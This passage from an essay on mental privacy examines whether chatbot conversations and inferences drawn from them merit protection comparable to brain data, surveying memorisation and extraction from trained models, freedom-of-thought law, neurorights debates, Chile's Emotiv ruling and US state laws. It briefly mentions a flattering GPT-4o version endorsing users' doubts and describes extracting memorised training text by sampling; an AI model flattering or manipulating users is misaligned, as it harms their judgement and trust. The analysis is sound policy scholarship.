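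A cheap sensor may reveal more when a company knows what the wearer is looking at. The neuroethicist Marcello Ienca told Scientific American that EEG can detect changes within hundreds of milliseconds of a person perceiving something. Such a signal could show how someone responded to a particular advertisement or political message, even if it could never show what they thought about it.

### What a trained model can leak

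People who don't hold the data can still obtain parts of it from a model trained on it, because the model can reproduce passages it has memorised. The experiments by Noor and colleagues described earlier assumed an attacker who knows the text just before the detail being sought. An attacker without that knowledge can use the model to generate a large amount of text and pick out the passages to which it gives unusually high probability, since these are more likely to come from its training data.

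Staab and colleagues cite earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and others, which found that memorisation rose roughly with the logarithm of both the model's size and the number of times a text was repeated in the training data. Each tenfold increase in either therefore added a similar amount. Commercial models may leak more than the small ones that Noor and colleagues tested. A model can also expose a confession just as fully by paraphrasing it, and a filter that blocks only exact copies would miss the paraphrase.

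Removing names before training makes a model less likely to output a name next to an intimate detail, and makes it harder for a reviewer to recognise a neighbour. It is much less effective at preventing a model from inferring personal attributes from the remaining text. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their study through a commercial anonymisation tool that deleted the places, people, organisations, dates, ages and numbers it detected. GPT-4's accuracy in guessing locations fell from 86% to 55%. Its accuracy across attributes fell by 41 percentage points where the comments had stated an attribute outright, and by about 8 where the researchers had found the attribute hardest to work out.

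These guesses can link a confession about someone's mental state back to that person. Place of residence, gender and date of birth together single out about half of the American population.

Extraction can expose only people whose words were in the training data, whereas inference, as Staab and colleagues point out, works on any text that someone gives to a model. Opting out therefore gives an individual limited protection. If a person keeps her chats out of training, they cannot be extracted from the model, but a model trained on other people's chats can still estimate her depression score from text she writes. Slingshot AI's model learned from a few thousand Ash users and is meant to score others who never fill in a questionnaire.

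### When the inference is wrong

A headset might record a high stress score for a woman whose chat log shows that she has decided to leave her husband, has not told him and is afraid of what he will do. Today's consumer sensors measure roughly how much of a state is present, while language also reveals what the state is about, which is usually what a person wants to keep private. On present evidence, a rule that protects the headset's score more strictly than the chat log cannot be justified by how much each reveals.

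Szoszkiewicz and Yuste make a better argument, that neural signals are partly involuntary. This clearly separates measured data from disclosed data, but not from inferred data, because someone whose pronoun use and late-night habits reveal her low mood did not choose to reveal it either.

Weak predictions can also do harm. In Zaman and Garimella's study, the model revealed private information about users who fit its stereotypes and mischaracterized those who did not. It identified only half of the women as women, largely because it associated technical subjects with men. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, and did not correctly identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

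Mistakes about mental health can do harm in either direction. Of the 29 people in Tieleman and colleagues' test group who had minimal symptoms, the model placed ten in the moderate range or above. Of the 127 with severe depression, it placed twenty in the moderate range or below. An insurer could charge the ten more, and a support service that relied on the scores could overlook the twenty. Neither organization could tell from a score that it was wrong. The people affected might never learn of the mistake, and those wrongly rated as depressed would find it hard to prove otherwise.

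Such guesses can also become training data. Tieleman and colleagues had too few users with questionnaire scores, so they added 2,413 who had none. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the scores of 521 of them from their conversations, and Slingshot AI's own partly trained model estimated the rest. The final model was trained on these estimates alongside the real questionnaire scores. For more than two in five people in its training set, the depression score was therefore an estimate that no one had checked with them.

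## Why might thoughts deserve more protection than other personal data?

Human rights law protects thoughts more strictly than almost anything else about a person. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most states, guarantees freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may limit how people act on their beliefs, for instance to protect public health, but they may never limit what people think, even in an emergency. Lawyers call this inner part of the right the forum internum. In *General Comment No. 22 (48)* (1993), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, wrote that nobody may force a person to reveal their thoughts.

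The rule plainly covers a thought that someone keeps to herself, but it is much less clear whether it covers one that has reached a company's servers.

### Is a typed thought still a thought?

Szoszkiewicz and Yuste argue that if thought is inviolable, the data that others can use to infer it should be inviolable too.

They draw this conclusion only for neural data, but their premise also applies to other data that let a reader infer thoughts. A diary or a chat log does this, often better than a headset, and so does a list of purchases on Ienca and Malgieri's definition. Because freedom of thought allows no exceptions, a court could never order a suspect to hand over a letter, or a bank statement that showed a motive, if that freedom covered all this material. Hardly anyone wants that result, so the argument needs another premise to identify which data should get the same protection as thoughts.

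One possible reason is compulsion, since the Committee's rule is about forcing people to reveal what they think. Nobody forced the woman in the invented example to write about her marriage, but employees are in a weaker position. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report to the UN General Assembly by the UN's then Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, describes technology for monitoring workers' brain activity as already spreading. It cites a warning from the legal scholar Nita Farahany that employers might punish staff for inferred thoughts about joining a union. A worker who must wear a brain-monitoring headset to keep her job is much closer to being compelled than a person who opens a chatbot at home.

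Another possible reason is that people sometimes think by writing. Shaheed quotes the Supreme Court of Canada's observation that many thoughts take definite shape only when people express them. Someone using a chatbot to work out whether she wants to leave her husband may not have a finished thought until she has typed for an hour.

Shaheed still did not include such writing in the forum internum. States may limit freedom of expression, which they could not do if expression had the same absolute protection as thought. He also noted that diaries and search histories already have some protection under the right to privacy, which states may limit for good reasons. Courts have given little guidance. By his account, the Human Rights Committee had decided at most one case on freedom of thought, and the European Court of Human Rights tended to avoid the subject. Under current law, a message to a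 chatbot probably falls outside the forum internum and has only the weaker protection of privacy.

International law does not define "thought". Farahany told Shaheed's consultation that the word covers only products of thinking with rich content, not emotions, inclinations or preferences. Others answered that emotions steer what people think and cannot be separated from it. Her reading is awkward for brain data because it leaves out the tiredness and focus that consumer headsets measure, yet covers the rich content in what people type to chatbots.

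### Does freedom of thought bind companies?

The Covenant binds states, not companies. But states must protect people from violations by others, so a government that let employers punish workers for their thoughts could itself be in breach. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights, but the principles create no treaty obligation.

Shaheed asked technology companies in general to examine whether their products might violate freedom of thought and to publish reports about it. He also asked makers of neurotechnology to obtain informed consent, let people revoke it and delete their data at any time, and process raw signals on the device where possible. Only the general request applies to a chatbot company that stores confessions for years, although Shaheed took seriously the idea that search histories might count as thought.

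Freedom of thought gives people more protection once somebody acts on an inference about their minds, because it also forbids punishing people for their thoughts. Shaheed wrote that states and private actors may violate this rule even when they have identified the thought wrongly. He describes an Indian case in which a court accepted a form of brain imaging as evidence that a defendant had lied about remembering a murder, and then passed a life sentence. The science behind such tests is heavily contested, and an inaccurate test adds a second injustice, but punishing someone for what is in her head would be objectionable even if the test were perfectly accurate. The same reasoning applies to a guess made from chat logs, so it makes no difference here how the mental state became data.

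### Privacy as the ability to filter

Privacy is a broader starting point because it applies even without compulsion. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) proposed a right to mental privacy, along with rights to cognitive liberty, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The last two protect people from harmful interference with their brains and from changes to their identity, so they have little to do with training data.

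Ienca and Andorno argue for mental privacy on the grounds that privacy is an ability as well as a right. People keep secrets by deciding which facts to share, and they make that decision by thinking. A device that records the thinking itself leaves them unable to hold anything back. They add that information in the brain is hard to separate from its source, and that someone could record brain signals without the person noticing. They conclude that the law should protect neural activity as well as the records made from it.

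This is a good argument, but the technology it concerns hardly exists outside the laboratory. Ienca and Andorno's own examples are modest. In one study, researchers could tell with 70% accuracy whether a volunteer secretly intended to add or subtract two numbers, where guessing gives 50%. Ienca and Andorno dismiss older ways of finding out what people think, such as interrogation, as too inaccurate because they rely on proxies like speech. But most people's chats now reveal more about their thoughts than a consumer headset does.

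The filter argument can be partly adapted to typed words. The woman in the example filtered what she wrote, so a right based on filtering gives her little claim over the words. It gives her a stronger claim over what software infers from them, because those inferences escape her filter much as brain signals do.

The 2017 proposal protected brain information recorded by a neurodevice. Ienca later widened it in *On Neurorights* (2021), which describes mental privacy as covering mental information "however collected or inferred" and uses a separate word, neuroprivacy, for neural data. The wider version better fits the reasons for protecting thoughts, since people mind losing control over their secrets whether a sensor or a language model exposes them.

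Supporters of this right disagree about whether it should be absolute. Ienca and Andorno accept that a court might order a brain scan of someone reasonably suspected of a serious crime. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe, whom they quote, would forbid this even for national security and make the skull "a domain of absolute privacy". *Brain Privacy Rights Are Not Enough*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, accepts that measuring a bus driver's fatigue with an EEG headset may be useful to everyone, but holds that no common interest could justify searching the same recording for the driver's politics or religion. Since both uses rely on the same brain data, a rule that separates them has to specify which mental states people may look for, and why. Such a rule would work just as well for the driver's chat logs.

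### Cognitive liberty and the people who did not share

Cognitive liberty means control over one's own mind. Ienca and Andorno adopt a version that is mainly a right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), Farahany treats it more broadly, as a combination of updated rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination.

Training on someone's messages does not by itself change her mind or take away her control of it. The trained model may do so later, for instance by endorsing her doubts, as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o did. Shaheed lists four considerations for deciding when influence becomes manipulation: whether the person consented, whether the influencer hid what it was doing, how unequal their power was, and whether harm followed. A chatbot that has learned from millions of reactions which answers please people raises at least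 the concerns about concealment and unequal power when it talks to someone who does not know this. This is a reason to limit how companies design chatbots, even if everyone whose reactions shaped the model agreed to share them.

*Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste and Goering, 2017), written with a group of neuroscientists, ethicists and engineers, proposes that people's neural data should be shared only if they opt in, through a procedure that states who will use it, for what and for how long. It adds that this would not be enough, because data from many willing people, combined with internet searches and fitness records, could support "good enough" conclusions about those who had refused.

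They proposed strictly regulating the sale, transfer and use of neural data, perhaps in a way similar to the American ban on selling human organs. But the problem they identified extends beyond neural data. For example, Slingshot AI built its depression model from chats, without any neural data.

### Rights inflation and the exceptional brain

The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz has sharply criticised these proposals, although he had earlier argued that the law should recognise cognitive liberty. In *Novel Neurorights* (Bublitz, 2022), he objected to the five rights that Yuste's Neurorights Initiative was then campaigning for and called for the campaign to stop.

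He argues that human rights are powerful because they are few. They override the decisions of elected parliaments, so every addition needs a special justification, and a long list would weaken the rights already on it. People who want a new right should first show that an existing one fails. He thinks mental privacy does not pass this test because the general right to privacy already implies it. In 1890, the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis described privacy as a person's right to decide how far to communicate their "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions". New rights also have drawbacks, since strict rules on neural data could obstruct useful research and strong mental privacy could keep evidence from courts.

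Ienca and Andorno anticipated the charge of rights inflation. They argue that their proposed rights meet the usual tests for a new human right, such as protecting a fundamental value, not repeating existing law and being precise enough to create duties. They also point to genetics, where international declarations recognised a new right not to know one's own genetic information once scientists could read genes.

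The two sides have moved closer since. Ienca now suggests treating neurorights by default as new interpretations of existing rights, and creating a new right only where interpretation fails. The advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council also leans towards strengthening existing rights, according to *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*. In *Neurotechnology and Privacy*, Kiesow Cortez (2025) reports another concern from the European debate, that with so little case law, a new right might accidentally narrow an established one. The dispute makes little difference for training data, because mental privacy would be open to limitation either way, and someone would still have to decide whether training is a good enough reason to limit it.

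Bublitz's other, more damaging charge is neuroexceptionalism, the belief that anything involving the brain differs in kind from everything else. He asks what makes neural data special compared with search logs, location records, banking data or health data, and answers, "Presumably, not much." The evidence on what today's sensors reveal supports him. But his argument shows only that similar data deserve similar rules, which lawmakers could achieve either by lowering the protection of brain data to that of search logs or by raising the protection of search logs and chats.

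He also asks why privacy of the mind should differ from privacy of the bedroom. *Minding Rights* (Ligthart and colleagues, 2023) offers a reply by listing how neurotechnology could gain access to a person's mental states, check her own account of them, and overrule it. A camera can settle who was in the bedroom, but a woman's own word is normally among the best evidence of whether she depends emotionally on a chatbot. A classifier's label now competes with her word. Her word should not always win, since she may be deceiving herself. Still, a company that stores labels about people's feelings takes over part of their authority about themselves, which it does not do by storing their addresses. I find no equally good reason for singling out the brain.

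Bublitz also rejects the comparison with organs, because people lose a kidney when they sell it but can share a recording and keep it. He sees no reason why a company should not buy data from consumers' motor cortex to improve a brain-controlled game. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* warns that once such sales become normal, employers or insurers may start to demand the data as a condition of a job or a policy. That concern applies even though people keep the recordings they sell, but the law could address it by forbidding certain buyers and conditions without banning every sale.

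### If a notebook can be part of a mind

A more radical argument would put some chats back inside the forum internum. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that thinking does not always stop at the skull. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while another person, Inga, recalls it from memory. They hold that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that it would be arbitrary to say that only she believed the museum was there before they retrieved the address. The notebook counts as part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and automatically trusts what is written in it.

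Several people and organisations urged Shaheed to accept that diaries, search histories and the contents of phones may themselves be thoughts, not merely expressions of them. He cites studies in which people, including some with dementia, used phones or social media as a substitute for memory. Someone might use a chatbot with a long memory in a similar way, to store her plans and work through her doubts every evening. One could then argue that because thoughts are inviolable and her chat history is part of her thinking, nobody may read it without her agreement, let alone train on it.

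The second premise is the weak one. Clark and Chalmers's conditions suit a notebook better than a chatbot, because a chatbot replies. A sensible user does not automatically trust what it says, and the company can change the model overnight. The chatbot may be more like a friend than a notebook, and few people would call a friend's memory of a conversation part of their own mind. Many philosophers reject the premise even for Otto's notebook. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a tool can be closely connected to someone's thinking without being part of it, as a pencil is when someone does arithmetic.

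Treating a phone as part of its owner's mind would also have an extreme legal result, because a judge could never authorise the police to search it, even in a murder investigation. Shaheed mentions complications of this kind in the justice system as a reason to hesitate.

Someone may be doing her thinking in a chat, and she will do less of it if she expects strangers to read along. Shaheed notes that pressure on expression can inhibit thought as well. This is a reason to protect private places for reflection, much as the law protects a consultation with a lawyer, whether or not a chat is part of someone's mind.

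### Norms instead of categories

Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared it. The theory does not rely on a special class of data. The five features of a flow are whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient tells her doctor about her drinking, in confidence, so that he can treat her. If he tells a specialist, the flow still fits the norms of medicine, but telling her employer would break them, even though the information is the same.

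Applying the theory to the invented message means looking at what changes between the chat and the training set. The woman wrote to a chatbot to get a reply. When the company trains on her message, a contractor who rates the answer may also read it. The purpose is no longer to help her, and the terms come from a policy she may not have read. Her husband, whom the message also concerns, took no part in any of this. This analysis does not require deciding whether "I don't love my husband" is a thought, an emotion or mental data.

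Susser and Cabrera (2023), in *Brain Data in Context*, apply the theory to neurotechnology in medicine, criminal justice and consumer marketing. They conclude that brain data raise serious privacy concerns, but for now these are the same concerns that gene sequencing and online surveillance raise. They worry that stressing how distinct the brain is could weaken efforts to pass stronger general privacy laws.

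Contextual integrity works best where the norms are old. People know roughly what a doctor may repeat, but they have had only a few years to form expectations of chatbots, which serve as search engines, diaries and confidants, sometimes within one conversation. Each of these uses has different norms. Surveys can show what users expect, but if companies train on conversations by default for long enough, users may come to regard it as normal. Nissenbaum answers that a flow of information must also serve people's interests and the purposes of its setting, so being customary does not justify it. Applying that test means returning to the arguments about what people stand to lose when others learn their thoughts. Perhaps for these reasons, *Privacy Protections in and across Contexts: Why We Need More Than Contextual Integrity* (Goering, Beck and colleagues, 2024) calls for protections beyond those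 the theory offers.

### The case against special status

The simplest objection to this extra protection is that people choose to share their thoughts, but that choice does not necessarily give up every interest in them. Someone who freely tells a company that she voted out of spite gives up the secrecy of that motive, and the company does not violate the forum internum by receiving her message. But a patient also chooses to speak to a doctor, and that does not allow the doctor to publish the notes. The objection also does not apply to inferred data, which people never chose to give.

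A related objection is that speech has always been evidence of thought. Juries infer intent from threatening letters, and spouses infer moods from a tone of voice, so it is unclear why the same inference should be worse when software makes it. Part of the answer is scale. A spouse observes one person and forgets most of it, while a classifier can label millions of conversations and store the labels. The law also limits the older kind of evidence. Ienca and Andorno write that the European Court of Human Rights distinguishes between evidence that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as a blood sample, and answers to questions, which a suspect may refuse to give. A stored chat resembles the blood sample because it already exists and the police can obtain it without the suspect's help. The objection therefore succeeds against absolute protection of chat logs, but it leaves room for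 stricter rules than those for a shopping history.

A harder problem is that neither lawyers nor scientists agree on what a thought is. Shaheed quotes a comparison between tracing a thought from start to finish and "asking where the forest begins". If mental data include everything from which someone could infer a mood, a law that gives them special status covers nearly all data, and the status means little. Supporters can reply that legislators already use loose categories such as health data. A better reply is that the law could regulate the act of inference, because it is easier to say that an employer used a sleep log to estimate which of her staff were depressed than to say whether the log is mental data.

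The last objection is that stronger protection could make chatbots less safe. Companies use real chats to make their models safer, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's responses to distress. A company that could not learn from such chats would find it harder to discover that its chatbot was failing a suicidal user. It could ask for volunteers, as Conduit did for its brain recordings, but volunteers may differ from the people in the worst trouble, and a model trained only on volunteers' data might serve those people badly.

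This is a strong argument against a complete ban. It is a weaker argument for training by default, because the benefit depends on what the company does with the chats. Conversations that teach a model to recognise despair could also teach it to keep lonely people talking. For neural data, Szoszkiewicz and Yuste suggest one way to link the use of data to public benefit, called data solidarity. Society would treat the data as a shared resource for the public good, contributors would share in the benefits, and valuable research would receive public support. The same approach could apply to data other than brain signals.

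### Access, use and training

A company can obtain information about a mental state, act on it, or train a model with it. Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish these, and the arguments apply much more strongly to some than to others.

Freedom of thought and mental privacy are good reasons not to force people to reveal their thoughts, and not to record or infer what they could not have known they were revealing. They are weaker reasons not to store what someone deliberately typed, since she wanted the company's system to receive it, though not necessarily to keep it.

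The prohibition on punishing thoughts applies to the use of inferences about mental states, regardless of their source or accuracy. An insurer who raises a woman's premium because a model inferred despair from her messages does the same wrong as one who infers it from an EEG. Cognitive liberty is also a reason to object to exploiting a person's mental state in order to change it.

Training a model punishes nobody and may expose nothing, since a model rarely repeats a sentence it has seen once. The strongest objection to training on a particular person's chats is that she shared them for one purpose and the company uses them for another. Her free agreement would answer that objection but not Yuste and Goering's, because it would still help build a model that can make good guesses about people who refused.

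## Do neurorights and neural-data laws cover what people tell a chatbot?

Since 2021, Chile and several American states have explicitly protected brain data. Their rules almost never cover typed messages, because they define the protected data by where a signal came from. The broader international texts are not binding. In the United States, the woman in the invented example gets most of her protection from laws on health data and broken promises, which cover only part of what she wrote.

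### Chile and the headset

Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to require the law to give special protection to "brain activity" and "the information derived from it". Szoszkiewicz and Yuste call this the first binding protection of its kind and report that the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul approved a similar amendment in 2023.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped initiate the amendment, brought the case that tested it. He had used Insight, an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino describe his complaint in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*. Girardi had to accept Emotiv's terms to use the headset properly. Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud and would not let him export them unless he paid for a "PRO" account. The company kept brain data for scientific and historical research even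 after a customer closed an account.

Emotiv answered that Girardi had expressly consented and could withdraw his consent at any time. It also argued that it anonymised its research data, so under Chilean law they counted as statistics and the rules on personal data did not apply.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Emotiv in August 2023. It held that using a person's data for scientific research requires their express consent to the research, and that agreeing to the headset's terms did not count as that consent. Anonymising the recordings afterwards did not make up for the missing consent. The court ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored about Girardi, and told the health and customs authorities to make sure the device and its data handling complied with Chilean law. Emotiv told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that it would delete his data and had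 halted sales in Chile.

The court's reasoning on research doesn't depend on the use of electrodes, and it fits AI training well. A chatbot company also collects data to provide one service and then keeps a detached copy to develop others, as OpenAI does with chats it has de-identified.

Chile's constitutional clause covers "information derived from" brain activity, which, taken literally, includes every sentence anyone has ever written. But special protection for everything would mean very little, and Girardi's case against Emotiv concerned a sensor's recordings. A Chilean who objected to training on her chats would probably have to rely on ordinary privacy and data-protection law, which might be enough. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* cites commentators who think ordinary law could have supported much of the result in Girardi's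 case too.

Chile has not settled how to treat inferences even when they are drawn from brain data. Emotiv's Insight headset turns its recordings into performance scores and guesses at facial expressions, but the court ruled most clearly on the stored recordings, not on the scores or guesses. In 2024 the health authority concluded that the headset was not a medical device because Emotiv sells it for research and personal use. The agency's ordinary powers therefore do not cover it. A bill with more detailed rules had passed the Senate and was still before the Chamber of Deputies in April 2026.

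### UNESCO and the Council of Europe

UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Farahany, who has argued for cognitive liberty, co-chaired the expert group behind it.

According to *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026), paragraph 17 of the Recommendation applies the same ethical principles to neural data, "indirect neural" data, and non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states. A guide to the text by the UNESCO commissions of Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom gives eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance as examples, all of which are bodily signals. A typed confession fits the wording of paragraph 17 at least as well, since a reader can infer a mental state from it with hardly any processing, but the examples suggest that the negotiators were thinking about sensors.

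UNESCO asks states to consider treating all three kinds of data as sensitive. It also asks for policies requiring an explicit opt-in or a legal basis before anyone collects, processes or shares the data, except in life-threatening medical emergencies. Legitimate interest is a legal basis in Europe, so a company that trains on chats without asking users could argue that it already meets this standard.

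Other, firmer provisions address companies that require people to hand over such data to use a product, and companies that use it for targeted advertising without prior consent. The workplace rules are the strictest. Neurotechnology at work should be voluntary, with an individual opt-in that the worker can reverse at any time, and employers should not share a worker's mental-state data outside the business without the worker's explicit approval.

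None of this binds a government or a company. Such texts can still shape later legislation, just as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU AI Act, according to *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* in Inside Privacy, from the law firm Covington.

Not every UN text has followed UNESCO's wider scope. In a report dated August 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to give neural data the highest level of legal protection, with limits on its reuse, and to ban coercive neurotechnology in the justice system. These recommendations, set out in Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026), are also non-binding.

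The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, comes closest to naming what people type. The committee for its data-protection treaty, Convention 108, is writing guidance on brain data. The *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neuroscience and neurotechnologies* (2026) define "mental information" to include "self-reported experiences", and mental privacy to cover "verbalised thoughts or declared preferences". The woman's invented message fits both definitions. But the general recommendations that follow mostly concern neural data, so the draft's definitions cover her message more clearly than its recommendations do.

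The draft has also softened in places. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neurosciences* (2025) placed neural data among the special categories that get stricter protection. The February 2026 version says only that neural data will qualify "in many cases". According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026), the committee asked in June for another version, which it aims to adopt at its meeting of 18–20 November 2026.

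The guidelines, if adopted, would interpret the treaty without creating new obligations. Much of that interpretation would concern an updated treaty, Convention 108+, which in June still lacked enough ratifications to take effect. The same committee is preparing separate guidelines on language models, also intended for adoption in November, according to PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026). Rules about training on chats would fit more naturally in those guidelines.

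### Four American definitions

American states have gone further than international bodies in that their rules are law. Colorado was the first to add neural data to a privacy act, in 2024 (Browning, 2025, *On the Same Wavelength*). California followed the same year, and Montana and Connecticut in 2025. Each state added its definition of neural data to an existing law, and the choice of law matters as much as the definition.

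Colorado's neural-data rule covers information that comes from measuring a person's "central or peripheral nervous systems" (the brain, the spinal cord and the nerves in the rest of the body) and that a device can process. But Colorado classes neural data as a kind of "biological data", which counts as sensitive only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, "for identification purposes". A startup that pools thousands of brain recordings to train a decoder, and has no interest in whose recording is whose, could therefore argue that the rule does not apply to it.

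California's law, the CCPA, also covers both parts of the nervous system, but only information "not inferred from nonneural information". This wording excludes emotions that software infers from a chat, a face or a voice. The law also gives people a weaker right than Colorado's does. A business can use sensitive information without asking first, and customers can tell it to limit that use only if it is using the information to infer characteristics about them.

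Montana added "neurotechnology data" to its genetic privacy law, which requires express consent. The definition excludes the "downstream physical effects" of neural activity, such as pupil dilation, breathing rate and motor activity. Typing is motor activity, so the definition excludes chat messages too.

Connecticut's definition of neural data, in force since July 2026, is the narrowest. Stanford Law School notes that it covers only data from the central nervous system. A wristband like Meta's, which reads signals on their way to the fingers, therefore falls outside it.

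| State | Decisive words | Nerves beyond the brain and spinal cord | Mental states inferred from text, face or voice | Duty before training on covered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | "central or peripheral nervous systems", if used "for identification purposes" | Covered | Not covered | Get consent |
| California | "not inferred from nonneural information" | Covered | Expressly excluded | Generally none until the customer limits the use |
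| Montana | Excludes "downstream physical effects" | Covered | Not covered | Get express consent |
| Connecticut | "central nervous system" | Not covered | Not covered | Get consent |

None of the four definitions mentions AI training, so each law applies the same requirements to training as to any other use. Connecticut's 2025 amendments come closest, in a separate clause that requires a company's privacy notice to state whether it uses personal data to train large language models. That clause applies to chats as well as brain recordings, but a company can satisfy it by disclosing the practice.

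Vermont's 2026 law, H. 814, recognises six rights, including freedom of thought and "mental and neural data privacy". The word "mental" might cover typed thoughts, which the other four definitions do not cover. But Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the law does not explain how people can exercise these rights or provide any way to enforce them.

There is no federal equivalent. The proposed Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study data that can reveal thoughts and emotions, and would create a federal definition of neural data. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in May 2026 that the bill had not advanced and doubted that it would in an election year. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

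### Narrow by mistake or on purpose?

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, thinks these laws fail to achieve their own aim. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026), he argues that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient. One of his complaints about the state laws is that many of their definitions leave out the peripheral nervous system, which is true of Connecticut's law but not of Colorado's, California's or Montana's.

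Solove's other, more serious complaint is that lawmakers adopted these rules to protect the privacy of the mind, yet companies can now learn a great deal about people's mental activity from non-neural data. He concludes that lawmakers must radically rethink how they regulate personal data in general. The evidence on what chat logs and headsets reveal supports him on this point.

Ienca and Farahany reached a similar view earlier. In a 2024 *Neuron* paper with Patrick Magee, they proposed legal protection for "cognitive biometric data", meaning neural data together with data from other biometric sources and sensors that can be processed to infer mental states. This category would cover data from heart monitors, muscle-reading wristbands and cameras used to infer mood. It would not obviously cover the invented message, because a typed sentence is neither a biometric measurement nor a sensor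 reading, unless a company also analyses typing rhythm. The older category of mental data, which Ienca proposed with Malgieri, does cover the message.

In Horiuchi's example, an employer receives a score that labels a job applicant emotionally unstable. The score comes either from a wearable device that reads neural signals or from the applicant's writing and old posts. It is equally accurate in both cases, and the employer uses it in the same way. But a neural-data law that defines its coverage by source applies only to the score from the device. An employer can therefore avoid the law by using the applicant's writing and posts instead.

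Horiuchi acknowledges that narrow definitions are easier to enforce. A regulator can find out whether a device measured someone's nervous system, but deciding whether a shopping list reveals a mood is much harder, and a law that depended on the answer would be easy to dispute. Horiuchi adds that a broad category could lend authority to bad science, because a law that calls a personality score "mental data" treats a guess as part of someone's mind.

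A second defence is that a definition based on what data reveal would cover the interviews, symptom questionnaires and sleep diaries that psychiatrists study, so rules written for consumer apps could delay research on depression. This defence is weaker, because legislators can exempt research directly. Colorado's privacy act, for example, already exempts data from studies that follow the federal rules on human subjects.

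Horiuchi proposes attaching legal duties to the act of inference, whatever the source of the data. The duties would apply when technology produces a score, label or other representation that can be linked to an identifiable person, and the company presents or uses it as evidence of what that person thinks or feels. A regulator could check this by looking at the product's documentation and at how customers use it.

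This rule would cover the classifier that labels the woman as dependent on her chatbot, and the company would have further duties if it built that label into a model. But Horiuchi explicitly excludes next-word prediction that assigns no mental meaning to a particular person, so a company that only trained on her sentence would have no duties under his scheme. Even a well-designed law on inference would therefore leave ordinary training to general privacy law, which is patchy in the United States.

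### What protects the message in the United States

The main federal health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies only to information held by health providers, insurers and their contractors. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that it does not apply to a company that sells devices straight to consumers without involving any of these bodies, and the same holds for a general chatbot. HIPAA protects the woman's statement that she has stopped taking her antidepressants if she tells her doctor, but not if she types it into ChatGPT at home.

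If she had instead written the message to a chatbot provided by her clinic, HIPAA would apply to the clinic and to the company running the chatbot for it. But HIPAA allows a clinic to release records without the patient's permission once it has removed eighteen listed kinds of identifier, such as names, dates and phone numbers, provided it does not know that the remaining information could identify the patient. The invented sentence contains none of these identifiers, so once separated from her account, it could go into a training set unchanged.

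For everyone else, the main federal rule is the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the FTC enforces. The ban does not require companies to publish a privacy policy or to let people see or delete their data. In practice, it works best against companies that break their promises.

The leading example is BetterHelp, an online counselling service. In 2023, the FTC alleged that the company promised to keep people's mental-health information private but passed email addresses and answers from its intake questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat and other firms for advertising. The FTC also alleged that BetterHelp told Facebook which people had been in therapy so that Facebook could find similar people and show them advertisements. The company agreed to pay $7.8 million, and the FTC's order barred it from sharing health data for advertising. Using some people's data to make guesses about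 others is the problem Yuste and Goering saw in brain data.

If a company promised not to train on the woman's chats and then trained on them anyway, the FTC could bring a similar case. It could also require the company to delete the resulting model. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures.

If the company's terms disclose that it trains on conversations by default, it has broken no promise, and the FTC would instead have to show that the practice is unfair. That means proving that it causes substantial injury, that people could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that no benefits outweigh it. The company can reply that users could have avoided the injury by opting out. That reply is weaker if the opt-out setting was hard to find, but the FTC would have to prove that too.

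State health-data laws protect more of what people tell a chatbot than neural-data laws do. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health. The act applies whether the person disclosed the information or a sensor measured it, and it expressly includes health information that a company infers from non-health data, including by machine learning. A company needs separate consent to collect or share such data for any purpose beyond providing what the customer asked for, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. People can sue under the act themselves.

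If the woman lives in Washington, the act covers what she wrote about stopping antidepressants, because it is information about her mental health and its treatment. Training a future model is hard to describe as necessary for answering her, so the company would probably need her consent. The act does not cover her feelings about her husband or the spite behind her vote. Her statement that she feels safer talking to the chatbot is not health data as she wrote it. It might become so if the company's classifier labeled it a sign of unhealthy dependence, since the act would then treat that inference as information about her mental health.

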